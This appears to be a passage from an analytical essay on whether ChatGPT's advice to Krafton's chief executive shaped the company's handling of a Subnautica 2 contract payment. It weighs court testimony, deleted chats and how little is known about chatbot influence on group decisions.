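This evidence is much stronger than a set of social media posts because it comes from company documents and testimony under oath. It shows that a chatbot's advice reached a leader and then shaped what his company did. But the advice doesn't look like simple flattery, since ChatGPT gave Kim much the same unwelcome answer as his lawyers on the main question, whether Krafton could avoid the payment. It became useful to him when it helped him work out how to proceed, much as a chatbot that raises doubts about an acquisition might still help the chief executive decide how high to bid.

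Kim already wanted to avoid the payment before he opened ChatGPT. The chatbot gave him a plan, and another source of advice after his own lawyers had warned him. A consultant might have done the same, though probably more slowly and with more people aware of it. Kim admitted deleting some of the relevant conversations, so nobody can now check whether ChatGPT also encouraged him. He testified that, like everyone else, he used it for "faster answers", according to Hitmarker's *Krafton CEO admits to consulting ChatGPT amid Subnautica 2 legal battle*.

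The effect on the rest of the group is even less clear. Hitmarker reports that Kim sent a link to a ChatGPT conversation about the contract to Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, so at least one colleague could read the advice herself. The published accounts don't report whether she or the task force found it convincing. They may have become more confident that the takeover was justified, or they may have privately doubted it and done what their boss wanted. The court didn't need to know what they believed to decide whether Krafton broke a contract.

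No other published case appears to trace a group's decision to a chatbot, and none shows a group's shared belief growing more extreme or more confident because a chatbot agreed with it. This absence is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since Kim's conversations became public only because the studio's former owners sued. Lawsuits also reveal the plans that went wrong, so if ChatGPT has talked another chief executive out of a similar scheme, nobody had a reason to sue and the conversation is still private.

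Dhanawade and colleagues advise companies to treat AI chats as records that a court may read, and to keep them under a retention policy. If companies follow that advice, later cases should be easier to reconstruct. But executives who know that a judge may read their prompts may word them more carefully, so those records could make private conversations with chatbots look more balanced than they were in 2025.
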